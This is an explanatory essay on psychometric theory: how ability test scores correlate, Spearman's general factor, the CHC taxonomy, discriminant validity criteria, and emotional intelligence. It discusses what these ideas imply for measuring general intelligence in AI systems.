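# Ability Classes and General Intelligence: How Abilities Correlate, How They Differ, and How to Test This in AI Systems

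## Abilities, test scores and correlations

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, mostly by giving the same tests to many people and comparing their scores. Two claims recur in its research on intelligence and now also appear in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that abilities form classes, with stronger correlations within a class than between classes. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on a second, but the first score is a poorer guide to how well that person can picture a cube turning in space. The second claim is that general intelligence includes all these abilities, so anyone who has general intelligence also has the specific abilities.

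About a century of test data is relevant to the first claim. The second is harder to assess because people mean different things by "general intelligence" and "contains". Understanding either claim requires a few ideas from the theory of testing.

### Tasks, scores and abilities

A task is a single piece of work that someone can do well or badly, such as finding the missing number in 2, 4, ?, 8, 10. A test is a collection of tasks, and the score is usually the number of right answers. An ability is a stable capacity to do well on tasks of a certain kind. Psychologists can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from test scores.

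That inference can fail. Kyllonen gives some standard examples in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A mathematics test that relies on diagrams partly measures the ability to read diagrams. Coaching in the quirks of one test can raise the score on that test without improving the ability. A vocabulary test captures only part of verbal ability, which also includes understanding whole paragraphs.

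What a test measures also depends on who takes it. Thurstone and Thurstone (1941), in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, pointed out that a vocabulary test that measures verbal ability in schoolchildren may measure something closer to speed in college graduates, who all know the words and differ only in how fast they get through them.

### What a correlation shows

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together across a group of people. The calculation starts with how far above or below the group's average each person scored on each test, measured in standard deviations (the group's typical spread). The correlation is the average, over the group, of the product of each person's two results. If the people who are above average on one test are mostly above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is the correlation.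 If scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, the positive and negative products cancel out and the correlation is about 0.

A correlation is calculated from how far each person scores from the group's average, so it doesn't show how high that average is. Suppose a class scores between 2 and 8 out of 50 in both spelling and arithmetic, with the pupils in the same order on both tests. The correlation is close to 1, although every pupil does badly on both. Another class scores between 46 and 50 on both tests, but the pupils' order on one test is unrelated to their order on the other. Its correlation is near 0, although every pupil is good at both subjects. A correlation also describes a group, so it can't be calculated from a single pupil's two scores.

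Even a strong correlation leaves room for exceptions. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) noted that musical talent and school marks correlated positively in one of the schools he studied, but the best musician there was far from the top intellectually.

A correlation can also come out too low for reasons that have little to do with the abilities. Spearman made this criticism of a large Columbia University study that had found almost no link between laboratory tests and college marks (an average correlation of 0.06). The students were already a select, able group, so they differed less from one another than ordinary schoolchildren do, and a narrower range of ability lowers correlations. Each student also took 22 tests in 45 minutes, while the examiner noted such things as the shape of the student's nose and ears. Such hurried, careless measurement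 adds random error to the scores, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

Spearman's remedy was to find out how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself, and to correct for the shortfall:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(correlation of test A with its repeat × correlation of test B with its repeat)

Spearman tested the formula on shooting at a target. A man and a woman each fired several rounds at the same series of numbered bands. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, the man's rounds with one another at 0.74, and the woman's rounds with one another at 0.36. The formula gives 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), which is 1 within rounding error. This is correct, because both aimed at the same bands. The correction is only as accurate as the repeat measurements it uses. Spearman had none for several of his school tests, so he had to assume how strongly repeat measurements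 would have correlated.

### The positive manifold and the general factor

At a preparatory school, Spearman compared boys' class ranks in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical notes apart. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. When scores on all the tests in a battery (a set of tests that the same people take) correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Later researchers found it in so many batteries that Kyllonen describes it as universal for tests of cognitive ability.

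One way to account for the pattern is to suppose that all the tests draw on something in common. A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher introduces to explain correlations among observed scores. With a single factor, the model for every test is

score = loading × factor + remainder

with scores and factor both in standard-deviation units. The loading is a number, different for each test, that expresses how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder holds everything else, such as a knack for that particular kind of question, or luck on the day. The model assumes that the remainder of one test is unrelated to the factor and to the remainder of every other test.

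Under that assumption two tests can correlate only through the factor. Multiply the equations for tests A and B together and average over the group. Every term that contains a remainder averages out to zero, and the average of the squared factor is 1 in standard units, which leaves

correlation of A and B = loading of A × loading of B

Suppose a number series test has a loading of 0.8 and a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.6. The two tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores across people) that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for the number series test and 36% for the vocabulary test. The remainders account for the rest.

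Spearman's school data follow this rule quite closely. A single factor fitted to his correlations has loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music, and their product, 0.62, is close to the observed correlation of 0.63. The match is poorer for mathematics and the discrimination of notes, where loadings of 0.75 and 0.67 predict 0.50 and he observed 0.45. The overall agreement is still informative because six loadings have to reproduce fifteen correlations. With only three tests, three loadings would have to reproduce three correlations, and a single factor would nearly always fit.

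A factor on which every test in a battery loads is called a general factor, usually written *g*. It summarizes the correlations between the tests but does not show what causes them. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the factor found by statistical analysis, from "theoretical *g*", the still unidentified brain mechanism that might produce it. There may be no single mechanism. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations can arise without a general factor, if each test draws on its own sample from a large pool of small mental elements and the samples overlap.

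### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share one fundamental function, or group of functions, and that whatever remains is different in each. He already knew of one exception. Two Latin tests correlated at 0.66 and two French tests at 0.71, but Latin correlated with French at only 0.59. After correction, the correlation between what the Latin tests had in common and what the French tests had in common was 0.86, less than 1, so each pair shared something that the other pair lacked. Spearman thought this happened only when tests were very similar.

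Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, made such groupings the centre of a rival theory. *The Factorial Isolation of Primary Abilities* (Thurstone, 1936) first reported his study, in which 240 student volunteers each spent fifteen hours taking 56 tests. His method allowed for several factors and favoured solutions with as many zero loadings as possible, so that each test depended on only a few factors. It produced twelve factors. Seven of them had a fairly clear meaning, among them number, visualising, memory and word fluency, and none was a general factor. Thurstone published the full account in 1938 as *Primary Mental Abilities*.

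Thurstone reported that the factors did not correlate with one another, which would rule out *g*. This is weaker evidence than it looks because his analysis kept the factors at right angles, so they could not correlate. The volunteers were also mostly university students, the kind of selected group in which Spearman had expected low correlations.

Thurstone later dropped the requirement that primary abilities be uncorrelated. In their study of eighth-grade children, Thurstone and Thurstone let the primary abilities correlate and extracted a second-order general factor, meaning a factor that accounts for correlations among other factors. They thought it might be the one Spearman had described. The primary abilities remained distinct, however, and even two synonym tests measured different ones. A test that asked children to pick a synonym from a printed list had a loading of 0.68 on verbal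 comprehension and almost none on word fluency. A test that asked them to write three synonyms for each of a list of easy words had a loading of 0.51 on word fluency and almost none on verbal comprehension.

A test score can depend at once on a general factor, on a group factor shared only by tests of the same ability class, and on something specific to that test. The American psychologist John Carroll applied this idea on a large scale in 1993. According to Kyllonen, Carroll reanalysed 460 data sets from most of a century of research and arranged the results in three layers, with general ability at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Carroll compared the content of the tests to decide which factors from different studies were the same, so the hierarchy is based partly on expert judgement as well as on statistics.

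Raymond Cattell and John Horn had meanwhile developed a similar list of broad abilities from a distinction between fluid ability (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallised ability (acquired knowledge). Their work was combined with Carroll's to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy, or CHC, now the standard classification of human abilities. According to McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, the test author Richard Woodcock arranged the joint name in 1999 because Riverside Publishing was developing two intelligence tests with some of the same people, and they needed a common name for the model behind the tests. Despite the shared name, Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*. Horn rejected it as a statistical abstraction, while Carroll defended it but conceded in later work that it might be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the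 plural.

The taxonomy has general ability at the top (for those who accept it), some eight to ten broad abilities in the middle and about 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The table lists six of the broad abilities. Its tasks follow Kyllonen's descriptions of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, the commercial battery most closely tied to CHC.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Working out rules and solving unfamiliar problems | Find the missing number: 2, 4, ?, 8, 10 |
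| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Vocabulary and general knowledge | Name the object in a picture |
| Short-term memory (Gsm) | Holding information in mind for a few seconds and using it | Hear "7, 2, 9" and repeat it backwards |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Picturing and manipulating shapes | Pick out the design that matches a given one after rotation |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and combining them | Hear the separate sounds of a word and say the whole word |
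| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy things quickly | Circle the two identical numbers in each row of six, for three minutes |

Each broad ability is divided into narrow abilities. For example, fluid reasoning includes induction, which means finding a rule from examples. The boundaries are debatable. Carroll treated quantitative reasoning as part of fluid reasoning, whereas Horn had a separate broad ability for quantitative knowledge.

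### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to mean something that different abilities share, which shows up as a tendency for the same people to do well on all kinds of tests. AI researchers mostly use the phrase for breadth and level, so that a system has general intelligence if it can do most of the things people can do, about as well as people do them. Some of these researchers have taken their list of those things from the CHC taxonomy. Breadth in this sense is coverage, meaning how many of the specific abilities a system has at a stated level, whether or not those abilities correlate across systems.

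High coverage and a large general factor can each occur without the other. Suppose ten AI models take tests of all six abilities in the table. If one model gets nearly everything right, its coverage is complete, even if the ten models' scores show no positive correlations. Alternatively, the scores might correlate strongly and yield a large general factor while the best of the ten fails most of the items on every test. *g* is not defined for a single model, because a factor describes differences within a population.

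Whether general intelligence contains the specific abilities depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means breadth and level of ability, it contains them almost by definition, because a system without them would not qualify as generally intelligent. If it means a common factor, it is one of several influences on each score, and two abilities were separable in Thurstone's synonym tests even though a general factor was present.

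## What makes a group of abilities a class of its own

Tasks that look alike don't always draw on the same ability, as Thurstone's two synonym tests showed. Psychologists therefore group abilities by how test scores correlate, and they accept a group of tests as a class only if it meets certain conditions.

### Conditions for a new class

Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (1999) gave a short version of these conditions in *Emotional intelligence meets traditional standards for an intelligence*. By "an intelligence" they meant roughly what the CHC taxonomy calls a broad ability. It must consist of abilities that tests can measure. These abilities must correlate with one another and with the intelligences that psychologists already accept, but some of the differences between people in these abilities must not be explained by the accepted intelligences. They must also develop with age and experience.

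A new class of abilities needs to correlate moderately with established ones. Tests that don't correlate with established ability tests may be measuring something else, such as a personality trait, while those that correlate almost perfectly measure an old ability under a new name. Austin and Saklofske (2005), in *Far Too Many Intelligences?*, described the acceptable correlations as large enough to be meaningful but small enough for the new intelligence to remain distinguishable.

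Schneider, Mayer and Newman (2016), in *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences*, proposed a longer list of conditions for adding a broad ability to the taxonomy:

- Researchers can describe its content well enough for separate teams to write tests of it.
- Performance tests can measure it, so that people show what they can do and don't just describe themselves.
- It develops with age and correlates positively with other abilities, as the established ones do.
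- Tests of it correlate more highly with one another than with tests of other abilities, even when the tests use different methods.
- It predicts something important beyond what established abilities already predict.
- It depends on specific brain systems that evolved because they helped humans survive and reproduce.

The condition about prediction is needed because researchers can create a factor by accident. Suppose a researcher writes five vocabulary tests that use nearly the same words in a different order. The five scores will correlate strongly and factor analysis will find a factor for them, but the factor reflects little more than knowing those particular words. Raymond Cattell called such factors "bloated specifics", and they don't predict anything worth studying outside the tests. Even among genuine broad abilities, many explain only an additional 2% to 6% of the variance in an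 outcome once general intelligence is accounted for. Schneider and colleagues knew of no theory of abilities whose parts had all passed this check.

The evolutionary condition is meant to exclude candidates such as "digital intelligence", because computers are too recent for natural selection to have produced a special capacity for using them. A group of computer skills could still meet all the conditions about correlations. Evolutionary history may limit what psychologists want to call an intelligence, but it does not determine which scores go together.

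### Six tests and two classes

The correlational condition has two parts, which psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability correlate with one another, and discriminant validity means that they don't correlate too strongly with tests of other abilities. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new test needs both, because anyone who proposes a new ability is also claiming that it differs from the ones already in use.

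Suppose a few hundred people take three verbal tests and three spatial tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Analogies | Rotation | Paper folding | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | | | |
| Reading | 0.60 | 1 | | | | |
| Analogies | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | | | |
| Rotation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | | |
| Paper folding | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | |
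| Mazes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

Each test correlates at 0.60 with the other two in its class and at 0.30 with the three outside it. The classes are distinct, but they are also related, since all nine correlations between them are positive. A general factor could account for the 0.30 that all six tests have in common.

Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2014), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed summarising such a table in one number, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio. It divides the typical correlation between two classes by the typical correlation within them:

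ratio = mean correlation between classes ÷ √(mean correlation within class A × mean correlation within class B)

In the example, this ratio is 0.30 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean a verbal test correlates as strongly with a spatial test as with another verbal test, so there would be no reason to separate the two classes. A ratio of 0 would mean the classes are unrelated.

The ratio also estimates the correlation between the two abilities themselves. Suppose the verbal tests depend on a verbal factor and the spatial tests on a spatial factor, all with loadings of 0.775. Two verbal tests then correlate at 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.60. A verbal test and a spatial test are related only through the correlation between the factors, so they correlate at 0.775 × (correlation between the factors) × 0.775. For this to equal 0.30, the factors must correlate at 0.5.

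Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, proved that the ratio is a variant of Spearman's correction for unreliable tests. In the example, suppose each person's three verbal tests are added into one total and their three spatial tests into another. The two totals correlate at 0.41, and each has a reliability of 0.82, calculated from the correlations among its three tests. Dividing 0.41 by 0.82 gives 0.5 again.

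The ratio measures discriminant validity but doesn't show whether the tests within each class correlate strongly, so those correlations need a separate check. If the correlations were only 0.10 within the classes and 0.05 between them, the ratio would still be 0.5, although tests that correlate at 0.10 hardly form a class.

### What the cut-offs are worth

Researchers usually treat two classes as distinct if the ratio is below 0.85 or, by a more lenient convention, below 0.90. Two abilities that correlate at 0.85 share 72% of their variance, and at 0.90 they share 81%. Neither cutoff comes from a theory of when two abilities become one.

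Henseler and his colleagues tested both cut-offs on simulated data with a known true correlation between two factors. When the two factors were really one, both cut-offs gave a warning in at least 95% of the data sets. When the true correlation was 0.70 or less, false warnings were very rare. Both cut-offs are therefore dependable in these cases, and the choice between them matters mainly for correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95.

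Real data often fall in that range. The same researchers applied the ratio to 10,417 responses from a survey of American customers. Satisfaction and perceived quality had a ratio of 0.95, which is too high under either cut-off. Satisfaction and perceived value had a ratio between 0.85 and 0.90, so they count as distinct under one cut-off but not the other. Both pairs passed a third test, which requires only that the ratio be reliably below 1. With so many respondents, even a tiny gap between two classes can pass that test.

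Rönkkö and Cho object to the ratio because it assumes that all the tests in a class depend equally on the class factor and have equal error. The distortion can be small but still change the result. If the loadings in both classes are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 produces a ratio of 0.51, and a true correlation of 0.88 produces a ratio just over 0.90, so classes that should pass a cutoff of 0.90 fail it. They recommend estimating the correlation between the factors directly, with its margin of error. They also reviewed several years of articles in three journals of organisational research and found that every study had treated discriminant validity as yes-or-no. The size of the correlation is more informative, since abilities that correlate at 0.5 and abilities that correlate at 0.84 both pass the usual test.

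### How unreliable tests mislead

Random error lowers correlations and can make one ability look like two, so a correlation between two tests can't be interpreted without knowing how reliable the tests are. Suppose a reasoning test and a mathematics test correlate at 0.60. If their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, Spearman's correction gives 0.60 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.80. If their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is about 0.93, which is too high for the tests to count as measuring separate abilities under either cut-off.

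Comparing correlations between classes with correlations within them removes much of this problem, because error lowers both. If random error in the example's six tests reduced every correlation by a fifth, the within-class correlation would fall to 0.48 and the between-class correlation to 0.24, but their ratio would still be 0.5.

The correction can also make a correlation too high if a researcher underestimates the reliabilities. The result is sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The reliability estimate depends on how the researcher obtained it. Rönkkö and Cho point out that estimates from comparing questions within a single sitting leave out errors due to time and to raters. For example, they miss the error from a person having a good or bad day, because the whole sitting takes place on that day.

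### Classes that come from the test format

Neither the ratio nor the correction can detect an error that affects several tests in the same way. If all the tests in a supposed class use the same format, people who are good at that format will score well on all of them, and the scores will correlate even if the abilities are unrelated.

Campbell and Fiske dealt with this by treating every test as a "trait-method unit". The trait is what the test is meant to measure, and the method is every part of the procedure that could also be used to measure something else, such as multiple-choice questions or teacher ratings. Researchers who measure only one trait by one method can't tell whether a high correlation comes from the trait or the method. They therefore have to measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in a single table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.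 The design works for any population that can take the tests, including AI models.

They illustrated it with invented data on three traits, A, B and C, each measured by three methods, and set four requirements.

Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. The measures of trait A by methods 1 and 2 correlate at 0.57.

That figure should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Trait A measured by method 1 correlates with trait B measured by method 2 at only 0.22.

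The correlation between measures of the same trait by different methods should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. This is much harder to achieve. Under method 1, traits A and B correlate at 0.51, just below the same-trait correlation of 0.57. Under method 2 they correlate at 0.68, so there the shared method has more effect than the shared trait. Campbell and Fiske thought this was usual in research on individual differences.

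Finally, the pattern of relations among the traits should be the same for every method. In the invented data, A and B are the most closely related pair under all three methods.

The table also gives a rough measure of how much sharing a method raises a correlation. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when both are measured by method 1 and at 0.22 when the methods differ, a difference of 0.29.

Traits can appear to form a class because they were measured in the same way. In a 1934 study, Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey had students rate one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also measured the same traits with a word-association test. The ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at between 0.63 and 0.78, which on its own would suggest a tight class. But ratings of courtesy correlated with the word-association measure of courtesy at only 0.13, and the highest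 such correlation for any of the four traits was 0.16. The ratings probably reflected students' general opinion of a classmate, a problem psychologists call the halo effect.

The opposite failure occurred with social intelligence, the ability to understand and deal with people. In 1936 the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike compared parts of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test with parts of a general test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske picked out a memory task, a comprehension task and a vocabulary task from each test. The social versions asked about names and faces, jokes and people's states of mind.

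The average correlation was 0.28 among the three social tests, 0.48 among the three alertness tests, and 0.36 between the two sets. The social tests thus correlated more strongly with the alertness tests than with one another. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is 0.36 ÷ √(0.28 × 0.48), or 0.98. On this evidence, the social tests did not measure a separate ability.

The same correlations can also be grouped by task instead of topic. The two comprehension tests correlated at 0.48 and the two vocabulary tests at 0.47, while tests that differed in both topic and task averaged 0.33. Someone who studies comprehension would treat it as the trait and the topic, social or abstract, as the "method", while someone who studies social intelligence would treat the topic as the trait and the task as the method.

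Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, built this ambiguity into an updated version of the matrix. They treat the two ways of grouping the measures as equals, correct all the correlations for measurement error, and test each requirement statistically, whereas Campbell and Fiske judged the table by eye. Their example uses data on 18,047 students from an international study of mathematics and science. It covers the students' achievement, interest, enjoyment, self-concept and how much they value the work in each of five school subjects, with the subject taking the place of the method. A link between a student's interest and achievement in physics may be worth studying in itself.

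Researchers still need simple comparisons of this kind because more complex models, meant to divide each score into a trait part, a method part and error, often produce impossible results or no solution, even with artificial data made to fit them.

### Emotional intelligence as a test case

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand, use and manage emotions. It has been tested for longer and more publicly than most proposed additions to the taxonomy. In 1999 studies, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey gave 503 adults and 229 adolescents a test with twelve kinds of task, ranging from recognising the emotion in a face to working out how a feeling is likely to change over time. Scores on all twelve correlated positively, and the analysis found a single general factor as well as three or four smaller groups. Scores also rose with age.

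Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews repeated the work and published their objections in 2001. They too found that all the tasks correlated positively, but the correlations were lower than is usual for ability tests, the factors were less stable, and some of the most important parts of the test were among the least reliable. Their main objection was to the scoring. The answer to a vocabulary question can be looked up, but it is less clear who decides how much happiness a face shows.

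The test's developers scored it with two answer keys. The consensus key gave credit for each answer according to how many others chose it, so if 56% of the sample saw moderate happiness in a face, that answer earned 0.56 of a point. The expert key used the answers of two of the developers. Roberts and his colleagues found that the general factors from the two keys correlated at only 0.26. If two ways of scoring the same answers give such different results, at least one of them is not measuring the ability. The researchers suggested that the consensus key might reward conformity.

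Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*, replied that two experts were too few and that the first test had been an experiment. For a new test, they replaced the two authors who had served as experts with 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers. More than 2,000 people took the new test, and their scores under the expert and consensus keys correlated at 0.98. They also pointed out that the Wechsler test, a standard intelligence test for adults, relies on its developers' judgement to score answers in several sections, such as vocabulary.

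The new figure resolves the complaint that the keys disagree, but it doesn't show that the answers are right, and Mayer and colleagues acknowledged that agreement alone could not settle this. They also argued that emotional information concerns relations between people, so what most people take an expression to mean is good evidence of what it means. That is plausible for reading a face but weaker for hard questions. Austin and Saklofske explained that if a subtle social problem takes above-average ability to solve, most people will probably get it wrong. They also doubted that emotion researchers are necessarily experts at handling emotions, and concluded that the label "intelligence" might be premature.

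According to Schneider and colleagues, some later tests avoid the dispute by marking answers against established research findings on what causes which emotions. The correlations with older abilities are also in the acceptable range. Emotional intelligence correlates at about 0.35 with verbal intelligence, which is clearly positive. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is still only 0.43, if the reliabilities are about 0.74 for the emotional test and 0.9 for the verbal test. In a separate study, more than 800 college students took several hours of tests of emotional intelligence and CHC abilities, and the results were consistent with emotional intelligence being a broad ability on the same level as the others.

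The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many earlier ones. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, gathered 2,322 correlations from 87 studies with 24,627 participants. They sorted the tests into three groups. People-centred tests covered emotional, social and personal intelligence, the last of which is the ability to reason about personality. Thing-centred tests covered spatial, quantitative and abstract reasoning. Mixed tests, such as vocabulary and reading, concern both people and things. The average correlations, corrected for unreliability, were:

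| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | 0.43 | | |
| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.62 | |
| Thing-centred | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The people-centred tests correlate more strongly with one another than with either of the other groups, and so do the thing-centred tests. Using the averages, the ratio for people-centred against thing-centred abilities is 0.29 ÷ √(0.43 × 0.74), or about 0.51, almost the same as for the verbal and spatial tests in the worked example. For people-centred against mixed abilities, it is about 0.70. Both ratios are rough because each average comes from a different set of studies, but they are well below the usual cut-offs.

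The people-centred abilities, however, correlate much less strongly with each other than the thing-centred ones do, mainly because of social intelligence. Social tests correlated with emotional ones at only 0.23, no more strongly than with tests about things. They also correlated with processing speed and short-term memory, which the emotional and personal tests hardly did. This may be partly because the social tests were unreliable. Their reliabilities averaged 0.63 and went as low as 0.10, and at 0.10, correcting for unreliability more than triples the observed correlation, along with any chance error in it. So the evidence for emotional intelligence as a class is fairly good, but the evidence for a wider class of all people-centred abilities is weaker.

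Emotional intelligence also has divisions within it. General tests of it correlated with one another at 0.52, and tests that only ask people to recognise emotions correlated with one another at 0.57, but the correlation between the two kinds was 0.33. Whether this makes one class or two depends on how fine a division the researcher wants. Schneider and colleagues expect such answers to vary, because adding tests to a small battery can split a class or merge it with a closely related one.

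### One name for two abilities, two names for one

Names can hide the structure of abilities because one name can cover quite different things. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008) complained in *Emotional intelligence* that some researchers use the term for a set of mental abilities, while others use it for a mixture of positive traits such as happiness, self-esteem and optimism, which they usually measure by questionnaire. In studies with 1,422 participants, Austin and Saklofske and their co-workers found that questionnaire scores correlated at 0.44 with extraversion and 0.41 with agreeableness, which are personality traits. Scores on such questionnaires have little or no correlation with scores on intelligence tests, so they fail the condition that an ability must be related to other abilities. Researchers can therefore learn little about one kind of emotional intelligence from findings about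 the other.

The reverse problem is one ability with two names, which can happen when two teams each compare a new test with established tests but not with each other's. Emotional and personal intelligence may be an example. Each correlates at about 0.35 with verbal intelligence and at less than 0.30 with the main personality traits, so each looks new when compared with established abilities and traits. But Bryan and Mayer found that the two correlate with each other at 0.70, whereas different tests of emotional intelligence correlate with one another at only 0.50. Campbell and Fiske's requirements give no reason to separate two abilities if their tests correlate more strongly with each other than tests of the same ability do. Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis contained only 14 correlations involving personal intelligence, so the 0.70 figure may change. They also allow that the two may turn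 out to be a single broad ability.

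## Whether general intelligence contains the specific abilities

"General intelligence" can mean a whole collection of abilities, a factor common to all mental tests, the top level of a hierarchy of abilities, or an index calculated from test scores. The collection contains the specific abilities by definition, but the common factor does not contain them. The hierarchy and the index make the claim that general intelligence contains the specific abilities look truer than it is.

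### The whole collection of abilities

Several well-known definitions of human intelligence describe it as a collection, and *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) cites two of them. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys defined intelligence as a person's "entire repertoire" of intellectual skills and knowledge at a given time. David Wechsler, who wrote the Wechsler tests, called it an "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal with the environment. Under Humphreys's definition, the claim that general intelligence contains the specific abilities is true by definition, however those abilities correlate.

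Anyone who uses such a definition still has to decide which abilities belong in the collection, how good a person must be at each, and how to combine them. If general intelligence requires at least 60% on each of the six verbal and spatial tests in the previous section's example, everyone who has it can do all six kinds of task. If it requires only an average of 60%, a person who scores 72% on five tests and zero on mazes also qualifies, so the superset claim fails.

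Gignac and Szodorai reject definitions of this kind because they list a few examples and leave out most of the abilities that researchers have identified. They define intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve new goals through perception and thought. They use the term "general intelligence" only for what different abilities share.

### What all the tests have in common

In the six-test example, tests of the same class correlate at 0.60 and tests of different classes at 0.30. If a general factor is equally related to all six tests, it must account for the 0.30 correlation between a verbal and a spatial test. Its loading on each test is therefore √0.30, or about 0.55, and it accounts for 30% of each test's variance. This leaves 0.30 of the correlation between two verbal tests unexplained, so a verbal factor accounts for another 30% of the variance in each verbal test. A spatial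 factor does the same for the spatial tests. The remaining 40% of the variance is specific to each test and includes random error.

A common factor is therefore closer to what the abilities share than to all of them combined. If the battery contained only the three verbal tests, their common factor would account for 60% of the variance in each. Adding the spatial tests brings in a second ability class but halves the share of variance that all the tests have in common.

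People who score high on the general factor are more likely to be strong in each specific ability, but not certain to be strong in any of them. If scores follow a bell curve, people one standard deviation above average on the general factor have a mean score 0.55 standard deviations above average on the vocabulary test, and about a quarter of them score below average on it. Even among people two standard deviations above average on the general factor, about one in ten has a below-average vocabulary score.

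Researchers often measure the general factor by a shortcut that makes it look larger. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. In the example all six weights are equal, so the component ranks people exactly as their summed scores do. Its share of the total variance is (1 + 2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.30) ÷ 6, or 52%. That is much more than 30%, because a sum of scores also includes whatever is specific to the classes and to the single tests:

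| Source of variance | Share of each test | Share of the summed score |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 30% | 58% |
| Verbal and spatial factors | 30% | 29% |
| The single test, including error | 40% | 13% |

The general factor accounts for a larger share of the variance in the sum because it affects all six scores in the same direction, while the parts specific to each test partly cancel out. It accounts for 58% of the first component, which accounts for 52% of the total variance, and multiplying the two gives the original 30%. If there were no general factor and the verbal and spatial tests did not correlate with each other, the first component would still account for 37% of the total variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines the general factor of AI benchmark scores as the first principal component, so percentages calculated this way are not directly comparable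 with the general factor's 30%.

Fitting a single common factor to the scores does not fully solve the problem. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them. A single fitted factor described 47% of the variance on average, and 29% when the correlations were limited to between 0 and 0.5. A sizeable first factor therefore shows little more than that the correlations are positive and fairly large.

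### The top level of a hierarchy

Diagrams of the CHC taxonomy put general ability above the broad abilities, which can suggest that it includes them. Two statistical models give these diagrams a more precise meaning.

In the higher-order model, *g* influences the broad abilities, which in turn influence the test scores. The verbal and spatial abilities in the example correlate at 0.5. A loading of 0.71 on *g* for each would account for this, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Half of the variance in verbal ability would then come from *g*, and the other half would be independent of it. *g* is "above" verbal ability in this model only in the sense that it influences it. If either contains the other, verbal ability contains *g*, because part of verbal ability is due to *g*.

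In the bifactor model, *g* and the group factors separately and directly affect test scores, and they are uncorrelated. The model's verbal factor is what the verbal tests still share once *g* is removed, so *g* and the verbal factor do not contain any part of each other.

The six-test example fits both models equally well, but the higher-order model is more restrictive. In that model, *g* affects scores on verbal tests only through verbal ability, so the ratio of the general share to the verbal share must be the same for every verbal test. The bifactor model lets this ratio vary, so one verbal test might be 40% general and 20% verbal, and another 20% general and 40% verbal. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that no comprehensive evidence yet favours either model.

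Two ability classes are not enough to determine how much of the variance in test scores *g* explains. The 30% figure assumes that verbal and spatial ability are equally related to *g*, but their correlation of 0.5 could also come from loadings of 1.0 and 0.5 on *g*. In that case, *g* would account for 60% of the variance in each verbal test and 15% in each spatial test. With three classes, there are three correlations from which to estimate three loadings, so the assumption is no longer needed.

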